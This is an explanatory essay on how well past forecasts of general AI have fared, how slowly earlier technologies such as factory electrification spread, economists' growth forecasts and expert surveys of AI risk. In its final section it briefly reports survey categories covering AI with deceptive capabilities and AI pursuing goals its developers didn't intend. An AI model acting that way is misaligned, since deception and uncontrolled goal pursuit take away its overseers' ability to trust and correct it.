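People have predicted general AI for almost as long as they have tried to build it, and some of their deadlines have passed. In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. His standard was close to full automation of labor (FAOL), and no machine meets it in 2026, 46 years after his deadline.

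Simon was more optimistic than most of his field. In 1972, Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take for computers to show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Nobody chose five years, one chose ten, 17 chose 20, 19 chose 50 and 25 chose more than 50, according to *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). The paper labels these figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people.

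On that reading, 18 of Michie's scientists expected human-level machines by 1992 and were wrong. The 25 who expected to wait more than 50 years have been right so far. The other 19 predicted 2022, the year OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and how far off they were depends on what counts as general AI. The early researchers' reputation for wild optimism probably comes from the few who published bold predictions.

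By 2006, opinion was even more pessimistic. At a conference marking 50 years since the Dartmouth workshop, 123 people voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report that 41% said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said never.

Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people to a poll in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. They asked about machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", an easier standard than the one in AI Impacts' surveys. The median respondent gave such machines a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The median 50% date was 2040 among the 72 respondents from two conferences on general AI and 2050 among the 29 from a list of the most-cited AI researchers. No such machine had arrived by 2022, which is what should usually happen with a 10% forecast,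 and 2040 is still 14 years away.

Researchers' dates then moved later before they moved earlier. AI Impacts' respondents gave 2061 in 2016, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported 2060 from a 2019 survey, but by December 2024 the date was back to 2042. These surveys used different definitions and samples, so changes of mind explain only part of the swing. Zhang and colleagues also asked 49 people from the 2016 survey the same question again. The group's combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, though a shift that size could occur by chance in such a small group. Over the same three years, researchers' date for an AI writing a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, with no similar shift in their date for general AI.

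### The claim that AI is always 20 years away

According to an old joke, general AI is always 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They used predictions collected by two researchers at the nonprofit Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The researchers had searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level machines. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction was a range and the median if it summarized several experts. If a prediction was for partial AI or superintelligence instead, he used its date without adjusting it.

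Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts showed no sign of knowing more than anyone else, and that newer predictions might repeat the errors of the failed ones. They found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

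The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. They had apparently misread a column that recorded the basis of each prediction. One of its labels, "expert authority", seems to cover experts who relied on intuition as well as non-experts who relied on experts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recalculated the results by profession:

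| Who made the prediction | AI 10–25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, but the professions do appear to differ. Mainstream AI researchers were about half as likely as specialists in general AI to choose a date 10 to 25 years ahead. Sarma and colleagues still quoted the original finding in 2026, after it had been corrected, without mentioning the error.

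The comparison with failed predictions is also weaker than it looks. By 2012, a prediction from 1985 could have failed only if it put AI less than 27 years ahead, so failed predictions would cluster at short time spans even if people chose their dates at random. The collection also seems to count Michie's whole poll as one prediction, which gives the cautious majority of its respondents no more weight than a single enthusiast.

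It can be rational to keep saying that general AI is 20 years away. Someone who gives it a 3.4% chance of arriving in any year, however long it has already taken, will always see a 50% chance of it arriving within 20 years. But if the chance had been 3.4% every year since 1956, general AI would have had a 91% chance of arriving by now. People who said "20 years" throughout that period were therefore probably too optimistic for most of it. The same answer could still be right in 2026, because AI systems are much closer to human ability than they were in 1956.

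### Long forecasts in other fields

Good evidence about the accuracy of long-range forecasts is scarce. The best test would be to collect many forecasts and wait at least ten years for the results, according to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. Scoring old forecasts is quicker, but Open Philanthropy found that many are too imprecise to judge or depend on information that is no longer available.

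One of the best-known lists of forecasts that can be checked dates from 1967, when Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, named 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. A panel rated the forecasts for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) and judged fewer than half to be good and timely. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with below about 50% in every other field.

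Economist John Kay makes a similar point in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). When he wrote, people still didn't mine the oceans or live in undersea colonies. Automated department stores were technically feasible, but customers didn't want them. Kay thought that projecting the trends of 1966 forward would have overestimated change in transport, materials and medicine, and underestimated it only in electronics.

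Computer forecasts have a good record, but Armstrong and Sotala give a reason to be cautious about expecting the same of forecasts of general AI. People are fairly good at predicting progress that comes from steady effort and money, such as the shrinking of computer chips, but poor at predicting when someone will have a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala point out that mathematicians seldom even try to predict when a major problem will be solved. The record of computer forecasts is therefore relevant if general AI needs only more computing power and many small improvements, but it helps much less if general AI needs a new idea.

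Military forecasts from the 1990s did better than Kahn and Wiener's list. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) assessed 81 forecasts about 2020 from five sources, including a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists rated whether each technology existed, from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). A forecast scored 1 if any developed country had tested a complete working system, put it on sale or used it experimentally. Kott and Perconti called the overall accuracy "quite high", but it differed greatly between technologies for handling information and those with mainly physical effects.

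This test favored the forecasters in several ways. Kott and Perconti left out vague forecasts and removed conditions such as "if research makes enough progress". Every forecast they scored said that something would exist, so a person who said yes to everything would have done well. A major weapon system also takes about 20 years to go from concept to first use, so some of the technology of 2020 was probably already being designed in the 1990s.

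Among the earlier studies Kott and Perconti review is one by a team led by Fye, who found that 14% of technology forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead came true on time, compared with about 38% of shorter ones. Fye's team counted a forecast as correct if its date was off by no more than 30% of the predicted wait. By that rule, a 2026 forecast that general AI will arrive in 2046 would be correct if it arrived between 2040 and 2052. Predicting when something will arrive is much harder than predicting whether it will exist by a deadline, which helps explain why the military forecasts scored so much better.

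In a smaller study, forecasters in 1981 judged whether 18 developments in mental health care would happen over the next 30 years, and got 13 right. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 13 right about 5% of the time. The result suggests some skill, but 18 questions in one field are too few to prove it.

The most careful work on long political forecasts comes from psychologist Philip Tetlock, who rejects the common summary of his earlier research, that experts predict no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) revisits questions he had put to forecasters in 1988 and 1997. They had estimated the chance that various countries would acquire nuclear weapons or that borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these forecasts could not be scored until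 2022.

Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting border changes. Accuracy fell as the forecasts reached further ahead, and it fell faster on topics where specialists had no advantage even at short range. They acknowledge that their samples were small, their measure of expertise was crude and their forecasters were rushed. They also chose rare events with known causes to give long-range forecasts a fair chance, and they note that Pakistan was obviously more likely than Ireland to build a bomb.

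The forecasters who did well over decades could generally base their predictions on a steady trend in computing, a weapon already in development, or a country's known reasons for wanting a bomb. Forecasters of general AI have good data on computing power and investment. But they don't know how much of either is needed to build it, and they have no earlier cases to compare it with.

In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared predictions by Americans with what later happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Expertise in the particular technology made no difference to accuracy. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. If the same holds for AI, forecasts of when it will transform the economy deserve even less confidence than forecasts of when it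 will be able to.

### Recent forecasts have mostly been too slow

In the past few years, forecasters have more often underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI and other fields. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could revise their answers. One question asked for the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives the median answers:

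| Group | Number who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Five AI experts are too few to represent their field. The superforecasters' answers are more informative, and they seem to have changed a lot. The answers LEAP's superforecasters gave in 2026 imply about a 45% chance by the end of 2051, roughly twice the tournament's figure for 2050. One question depends on Bostrom's opinion and the other on a panel's, but that difference seems unlikely to explain a doubling.

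The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a follow-up survey over the next few months, 78 superforecasters gave a median chance of 13% that cheap AI would be able to fully replace human labor by 2070. This was a harder standard to meet than Bostrom's approval, and the Institute offered no reward for accuracy. The answers were not fully consistent, since about 26% of superforecasters put the chance of such AI by 2070 at 50% or more, while 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years.

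Nobody can score those long forecasts yet, but the tournament also included short-term questions, and the first accuracy results came out in September 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, both superforecasters and AI experts had underestimated progress on three benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects; and QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. Sarma and colleagues report that MMLU scores rose from about 43% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, close to the level of human experts.

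LEAP's experts made a similar mistake in late 2025, when the Institute asked them to predict the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

The error was smaller than those percentages suggest. A reader of the Institute's post pointed out that the section had only 15 problems. When the experts answered, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts had in effect predicted two correct answers, and a difference of three problems made their forecast look five years too slow. Such errors are still hard to dismiss because they have recurred on different tests and with different forecasters.

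Some forecasters have expected progress too soon. Progress on software tasks has fallen behind the *AI 2027* scenario, and Sarma and colleagues note that in late 2025 its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his date for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030.

Forecasts of what AI can do at work are much harder to score. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey of people at three AI conferences. The median respondent thought that AI could already do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid to do, and expected the share to reach 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The five-year forecast came due in 2023, but nobody can say whether it was right because there is no agreed list of paid tasks to count.

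Forecasters who underestimate progress on benchmarks may still predict general AI too early. Sarma and colleagues warn that developers aim for high scores on popular tests and that test questions leak into training data. Both can raise a model's scores more than its usefulness. The recent forecasting errors are a good reason to distrust predictions of slow progress on benchmarks, but a weaker reason to move the expected date of general AI earlier by any particular number of years.

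### Why long AI forecasts are hard to calibrate

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes. Weather forecasters get a new outcome every day, but the first general AI can arrive only once. If it exists by 2051, someone who gave it a 40% chance and someone who gave it 80% could both have been reasonable.

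Asking more long-range questions helps less than it seems to, because a single event can affect many answers. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate this by rescoring their forecasts against hypothetical histories. The specialists' advantage over generalists would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. AI forecasts are connected in the same way, since a long halt in chip production would make optimists wrong about almost everything.

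Forecasters also learn little from their long-range mistakes. Armstrong and Sotala cite research finding that experts' judgment is best on repeated tasks with quick feedback. A researcher who predicts general AI in 2050 may have retired before anyone can check the prediction.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get around the delay with reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This gives them a reason to think hard now about the distant future, but it also rewards agreement, even on a wrong answer. During the 2022 tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' answers about Bostrom shrank by 42%, but nobody will know for decades whether they were converging on the truth.

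Another approach is to find out who was most accurate about recent progress and see what they expect later, as the Institute plans to do with LEAP's panelists. This is better than treating every opinion alike, but Sarma and colleagues caution that someone who is well calibrated on next year's test scores can still be badly calibrated on general AI. They find no evidence on whether AI experts or superforecasters deserve more weight. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on political and economic questions that resolved within about two years.

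Armstrong and Sotala advise greatly increasing the uncertainty in any date for AI. Doing so moves confident forecasts of arrival by 2051, whether high or low, toward 50%. Suppose one person's forecast is a bell-shaped curve centered on 2042, with an 80% chance of arrival by 2051, and another's is centered on 2060, with a 20% chance. Doubling the width of both curves changes the chances to 66% and 34%. The poor record of long forecasts is therefore as much an argument against great confidence that general AI will arrive by 2051 as against great confidence that it won't.

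Forecasts can also change what they predict. In 1965, Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling regularly. This trend became known as Moore's law, and chip companies began to treat it as a schedule, because any company that fell behind it would lose to its competitors. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore as later calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". In 1994, the American semiconductor industry used it as the baseline for a shared plan, which helped companies and governments coordinate their research.

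Forecasts of general AI may likewise affect when it arrives. An investor who expects it by 2035 has a reason to pay for data centers now, which makes 2035 more likely. But optimism can also cause delay, because unmet promises can set off another AI winter. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI companies share social circles and incentives, which could lead many of them to be wrong in the same direction.

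A warning can prevent the event it predicts. If forecasts of dangerous AI by 2035 persuade governments to stop its development, general AI won't arrive by 2035. Anyone who scored the forecasts afterward would count them as failures and couldn't tell whether they had been wrong from the start or had changed the outcome.

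## How long does society take to absorb a new technology?

It has often taken decades for most employers to use a new technology, and for laws and schools to adjust to it. Even if we knew exactly when general AI will arrive, we wouldn't know when either will happen.

### Cultural lag and the pacing problem

The American sociologist William Ogburn called this kind of delay "cultural lag" in his book *Social Change* (1922). He argued that a society's tools and customs depend on each other but change at different speeds. The tools usually change first, and the laws, habits and organizations around them catch up later.

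One of his examples was industrial accidents. Under the old rules, an injured worker generally had to sue the employer and prove negligence, which was more reasonable in a small workshop than in a factory full of powered machines. These machines were injuring large numbers of Americans by about 1870, but most states did not introduce workers' compensation until the 1910s, a lag of about 40 years.

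Legal scholars call a similar difficulty the "pacing problem", the subject of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), edited by the law professor Gary Marchant and others. Lawmakers write rules to fit the technology of their day, and legislatures, agencies and courts take years to revise them. For example, a 1986 US law let investigators obtain emails more than 180 days old without a warrant. Storage was expensive then, and few people left messages on a server for that long. The rule remained in the statute after people began keeping many years of mail online.

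Cultural lag and the pacing problem both concern technologies that people already use. Factory owners, for example, installed machines without waiting for workers' compensation. Slow institutions alone therefore don't show that general AI would spread slowly. Evidence about its speed of adoption has to come from how long people took to adopt earlier technologies.

### Why electric motors took 40 years to transform factories

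The best-studied example is the electrification of American factories. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a factory worked before electrification. One steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if another arrangement would have suited the work better.

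Manufacturers probably began to drive machinery with electric motors in 1883. At first, they mostly used the motors to turn the existing shafts. In 1895, a single motor at a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw power from a dam some distance away, but the shafts, belts and work routines inside stayed the same. Factories later adopted "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for a few machines, and finally "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor.

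Unit drive let manufacturers redesign the whole factory. They could arrange machines on one floor in the order of the work, so materials moved through faster. Buildings could be lighter because they no longer had to support heavy shafts, and one department could change its equipment without shutting down the rest. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the later productivity gain to these changes.

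| Year | Electric share of factory power |
|---|---|
| 1883 | First probable use |
| 1899 | Under 5% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

The 1899 figure comes from David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), and the two later ones from David and Wright. The delay was partly due to the price of electricity, which fell sharply only after about 1914, when large power stations began to replace factories' own generators. Owners also had working steam-powered plants that it did not pay to scrap. Many switched to unit drive only when they built new factories in the investment boom of the 1920s. According to Devine, some older plants were still using a motor to turn line shafts in the 1960s.

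The effect on productivity was late but large. For about three decades, American manufacturers' output grew less than 1% a year faster than their combined use of labor and capital. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew more than 5% a year faster. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

Electricity was probably not the only cause. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and Congress then restricted it. After 1920, industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier, so employers had a new reason to save labor and keep experienced staff. David and Wright think that the labor market and the new factories reinforced each other. If so, the 40-year delay depended partly on wages and interest in new investment, and the same motors might have spread faster in a different economy.

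### How long other technologies took

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, on average, with shorter delays for newer technologies.

The 45-year figure is a poor direct estimate for general AI. It covers the time from invention until a country begins to use a technology, so it leaves out the years from then until most people use it. But it also includes many poor countries that adopted inventions very late, while general AI would probably spread first in rich countries with plenty of computers.

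Computers are a closer comparison. In 1987, economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, argued that companies were going through the same kind of transition as the factories. They needed new skills, forms of organization and regulations, which typically take "decades, rather than years" to develop. Including support and training, a personal computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price.

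David also explained how a computer could complicate a simple task. An employee writing a business letter now had to deal with company templates, file servers, backups and equipment faults. The letter looked better, but writing it didn't necessarily take less time.

Economist Daniel Sichel offered another explanation for the weak statistics, arguing that computers were still too small a part of businesses' capital to make much difference to national growth. Official statistics also missed some of the benefits because they didn't count a company's investment in retraining and reorganization as output. These explanations can all be partly true. American productivity growth did pick up in the late 1990s, more than 15 years after IBM launched its first personal computer. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that information technology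 added about 0.65 percentage points to annual productivity growth in that period.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

In *AI as Normal Technology*, computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) apply this history to AI. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades because a capable model is only the first of several steps.

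In later slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives an example of each step. Researchers invent a method, such as a large language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early users start making simple apps with it. Finally, people and organizations change how they work to take full advantage of it. In his example, software eventually becomes extremely personalized. The first two steps can take months, but the last can take much longer.

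Safety is one reason to expect the later steps to be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting what doctors already knew. Hospitals that have seen such failures will reasonably want long trials of the next tool. A second reason, according to Prospect, is that unusual situations are common in real work. Self-driving cars took much longer than expected because so many odd things happen on roads.

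Both examples suggest that people are slow to adopt AI that doesn't work well enough. But general AI, by definition, would already have overcome most of these failures. Someone who expects unreliability to delay general AI until 2045 would be counting the same problem twice if they also used it to predict slow adoption after 2045. Adoption would still take time, because people would need to test the system, trust it, settle who is liable for its mistakes and reorganize their work.

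*AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. This is a fair criticism of the label "normal technology", but it matters less for the date of wide use, since a technology can be unlike any before it and still take 20 years to spread. It is still a good reason not to assume that slow early adoption will continue.

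### Why AI could spread faster

One reason is that most potential users already own the equipment they need. A factory owner had to buy motors and sometimes a new building, while an office worker can use a new AI model through an existing laptop or phone. Observer (2026) gives some support to this argument, reporting that about half of the users of Walmart's app have tried the chatbot inside it, while new web browsers with AI agents have struggled to attract users. However, trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganizing a company around one.

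Another reason is that AI could help install itself. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander points out that companies adopting computers had to hire technicians, security experts and programmers. A general AI could do all of that work and plan the staff's training. No earlier technology could do this, so we can't tell from history how much time it would save. It would probably save the most time on technical work and the least where a regulator or union has to agree.

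Alexander also notes that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than that of personal computer companies at the same stage. He estimates that PCs took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. He estimates that the equivalent lag for AI will be about ten years, with a 25% chance that it is under three. He measures this lag from the arrival of AGI until AI does half of all knowledge work jobs, which is a demanding standard because AI would have to do the jobs, not just help the people who have them.

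If the lag is longer than ten years, he thinks regulation will almost certainly be the cause. Even so, he thinks AI could begin with work that needs no government approval, and that its record there would help it win approval elsewhere. He gives the example of the self-driving taxi company Waymo, which he says regulation has delayed by only about five years.

AI would also keep improving while it spread. Alexander gives even odds that AI will go from matching ordinary knowledge workers to surpassing the best human experts in under four years, which is less than half of his median lag for adoption. A company that took ten years to adopt general AI might therefore install something far more capable than the original system. That could make adoption easier, because a better system needs less help, but it could also make regulators more cautious.

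### What companies' use of AI shows so far

The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same US Census Bureau question, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. At that rate of half a percentage point a month, half of all firms would use AI after almost five more years, and 80% after almost ten. The pace could easily change, since adoption often speeds up in the middle and slows near the end.

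These figures suggest that AI is spreading much faster than electric motors did. But they come from a yes-or-no question, so a firm that uses AI for one small task counts the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI. The first is like a factory that used a motor to turn its old shafts.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of respondents who reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. New agents may take more than a year to affect profits. Competition could also force companies to pass the gains to customers through lower prices, so agents may be useful even where profits stay flat.

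The gap between activity and results is clearer in programming. In research that MIT Sloan summarized in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not increase to match. At the highest figure, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before.

Some of the extra code may improve existing products without leading to a new release. Still, the result fits the history of factories. Faster coding helps less if people still have to decide what to build, test it and find customers. Companies may need to reorganize those steps before they get the full benefit, and running AI on existing devices doesn't make that quicker.

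The job market evidence is mixed too. Karger and colleagues cite a study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Researchers in Denmark found a similar fall, but it was only weakly linked to whether firms had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

This evidence supports the claim that people try AI quickly but reorganize around it slowly. All of it concerns AI that still needs supervision, so it can't show whether a system that could supervise itself would spread at the same speed.

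### Why economists expect modest growth

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about AI's effects. Everyone estimated how likely AI progress was to be slow, moderate or rapid by 2030, then forecast the American economy overall and under each scenario. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published the working paper in March 2026.

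On average, economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress. But their median forecast for economic growth was 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, barely above the recent average of 2.4%. They most often explained this by slow and uneven adoption, and many compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. Others mentioned an aging population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

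Their forecasts for the rapid scenario are more relevant to general AI. In that scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people do them today. Robots can help in any home or factory. A world like that would have general AI by most definitions. Even so, economists did not expect it to transform growth within 20 years:

| | Growth per year, late 2020s | Growth per year, late 2040s |
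|---|---|---|
| Economists, overall forecast | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Economists, rapid scenario | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts, rapid scenario | 3.7% | 5.3% |

Growth of 3.5% would still make the American economy about 25% larger by 2050 than under the economists' overall forecast. The economists also expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050 under the rapid scenario, down from 62% in early 2026. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million lost jobs, to AI.

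Karger and colleagues asked experts how likely rapid AI progress was and how it would affect the economy. Disagreement about the economic effects explained more of the differences in their long-term forecasts than disagreement about the pace of AI progress did. Suppose two economists each give the rapid scenario a 14% chance, but one expects 3% growth if it happens and the other expects 8%. Their forecasts differ only because they disagree about the economic effects. Economist Tom Cunningham had argued instead that people mostly agree about the economics and disagree about whether very capable AI will arrive.

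If Karger and colleagues are right, better forecasts of when general AI will arrive would leave much of the argument about its effects unresolved. But economists who forecast low growth don't necessarily expect slow adoption. An economist could expect every office to use AI by 2035 and still forecast modest growth, because construction or health care might hold back the rest of the economy.

The sample is another reason for caution. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and only 147, or about 3%, completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than the full group invited. Correcting for experience and region made little difference, but no correction can fully account for the ways that people willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI may differ from those who aren't.

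### AI's expected importance by 2040

LEAP's panelists also expect AI to have large effects fairly soon. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of ranking with electricity on Nate Silver's scale by 2040, a 24% chance of ranking with agriculture, and an 11% chance of reaching the next level up, where the example is the rise of humans. These add up to a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity.

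Their views have also become less divided. Among experts who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the share who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters changed from "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026.

The year 2040 is 18 years after the launch of ChatGPT. Electric motors took 36 years from their first use in a factory to supply half of factory power. The panel therefore seems to expect AI to affect society much faster than electricity did.

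This can be consistent with the economists' modest growth forecasts, because a technology can change how most people live and work without producing growth that looks extraordinary. In the 1920s, when electricity was transforming factories, productivity across the private American economy rose by about 22% in ten years, or about 2% a year, according to the figures David and Wright use. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected productivity growth of 1.5% a year in the late 2040s, or 2.5% in the rapid scenario.

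### The chance of wide use by 2051

The adoption lag can make a large difference to what happens within the 25-year window. Suppose that general AI is equally likely to arrive in 2030, in 2040, in 2050 or at some time after 2051. Suppose also that the lag before wide use is equally likely to be 3, 10 or 25 years. These numbers are invented, but they produce 12 equally likely combinations:

| General AI arrives | Wide use after 3 years | Wide use after 10 years | Wide use after 25 years |
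|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | **2033** | **2040** | 2055 |
| 2040 | **2043** | **2050** | 2065 |
| 2050 | 2053 | 2060 | 2075 |
| After 2051 | Too late | Too late | Too late |

General AI arrives within the window in three of the four rows, a 75% chance. Wide use begins by the end of 2051 in only the four combinations in bold, a 33% chance.

Using Alexander's lag instead hardly changes the result. If AI arrives in 2030, it has about 21 years to spread before the window closes in 2051, compared with 11 years if it arrives in 2040 and one if it arrives in 2050. Alexander gives a 50% chance of a lag under ten years but no figure for longer lags, so the chance for 2030 has to be a guess. If the chances of spreading in time are 70%, 52% and 8%, and zero for arrival after 2051, the average is again about 33%. His own forecast would be higher, because he expects AGI earlier than in this example.

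If AI speeds up its own adoption, shortening the lags to 1, 3 and 10 years, wide use begins in time in seven of the 12 combinations (58%). It would begin in time with any of the three lags if general AI arrived in 2040, and with the shortest lag even if general AI arrived in 2050.

The example also assumes that the lag is the same whenever general AI arrives. A later arrival would probably shorten the lag, since companies would have had more years to reorganize around weaker AI. If the longest lag after a 2040 arrival were 10 years instead of 25, the original 33% would rise to 42%.

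Measurable effects on the whole economy would take longer still. If they came five years after wide use began, they would appear by the end of 2051 in only three of the original 12 combinations, a 25% chance.

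## Do experts think society is ready for general AI?

Slow adoption would give workers, companies and lawmakers time to adjust to general AI. It would protect much less against a criminal with a stolen model, or a system its developers can't control, because a single copy could do great harm before most workplaces had adopted the technology. A country could therefore be ready for some effects of general AI and badly unprepared for others.

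Prominent statements about readiness rarely make this distinction. When Miles Brundage left his post as OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness in October 2024, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He treated whether they were on track to be ready in time as a separate question. In April 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told *Time* magazine that AGI was coming very soon and that he wasn't sure society was quite ready for it. Both men had inside knowledge of the leading AI laboratories but no special knowledge of schools, courts or welfare offices.

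Several research groups have since put more specific questions to larger numbers of experts.

### The chance of a catastrophe by 2030

The broadest of these studies is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Saeri, Graham and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland. Between September and November 2025, they questioned 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries about 24 dangers. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Each expert rated only the dangers they knew about, by dividing 100 points among five levels of harm from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

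On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 dangers more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies add no new safeguards. They then repeated the exercise on the assumption that governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. Five dangers stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentrated power. The results for some of the most serious dangers were:

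| Danger | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 22% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentrated power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals its developers didn't intend | 17% | 9% |
| Companies or states racing to release unsafe AI | 17% | 7% |

These percentages are less alarming than they sound, because the bar for a catastrophe is fairly low. A catastrophe means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to democracy or human rights. A loss of $100 billion is about a tenth of 1% of the world's annual output, and a cyberattack could cause it without killing anyone. The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks therefore includes the chance of purely financial disasters. GlobeNewswire (2026) reports that the researchers warned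 against adding up the 24 percentages to get an overall chance of catastrophe, because one disaster could count under several categories.

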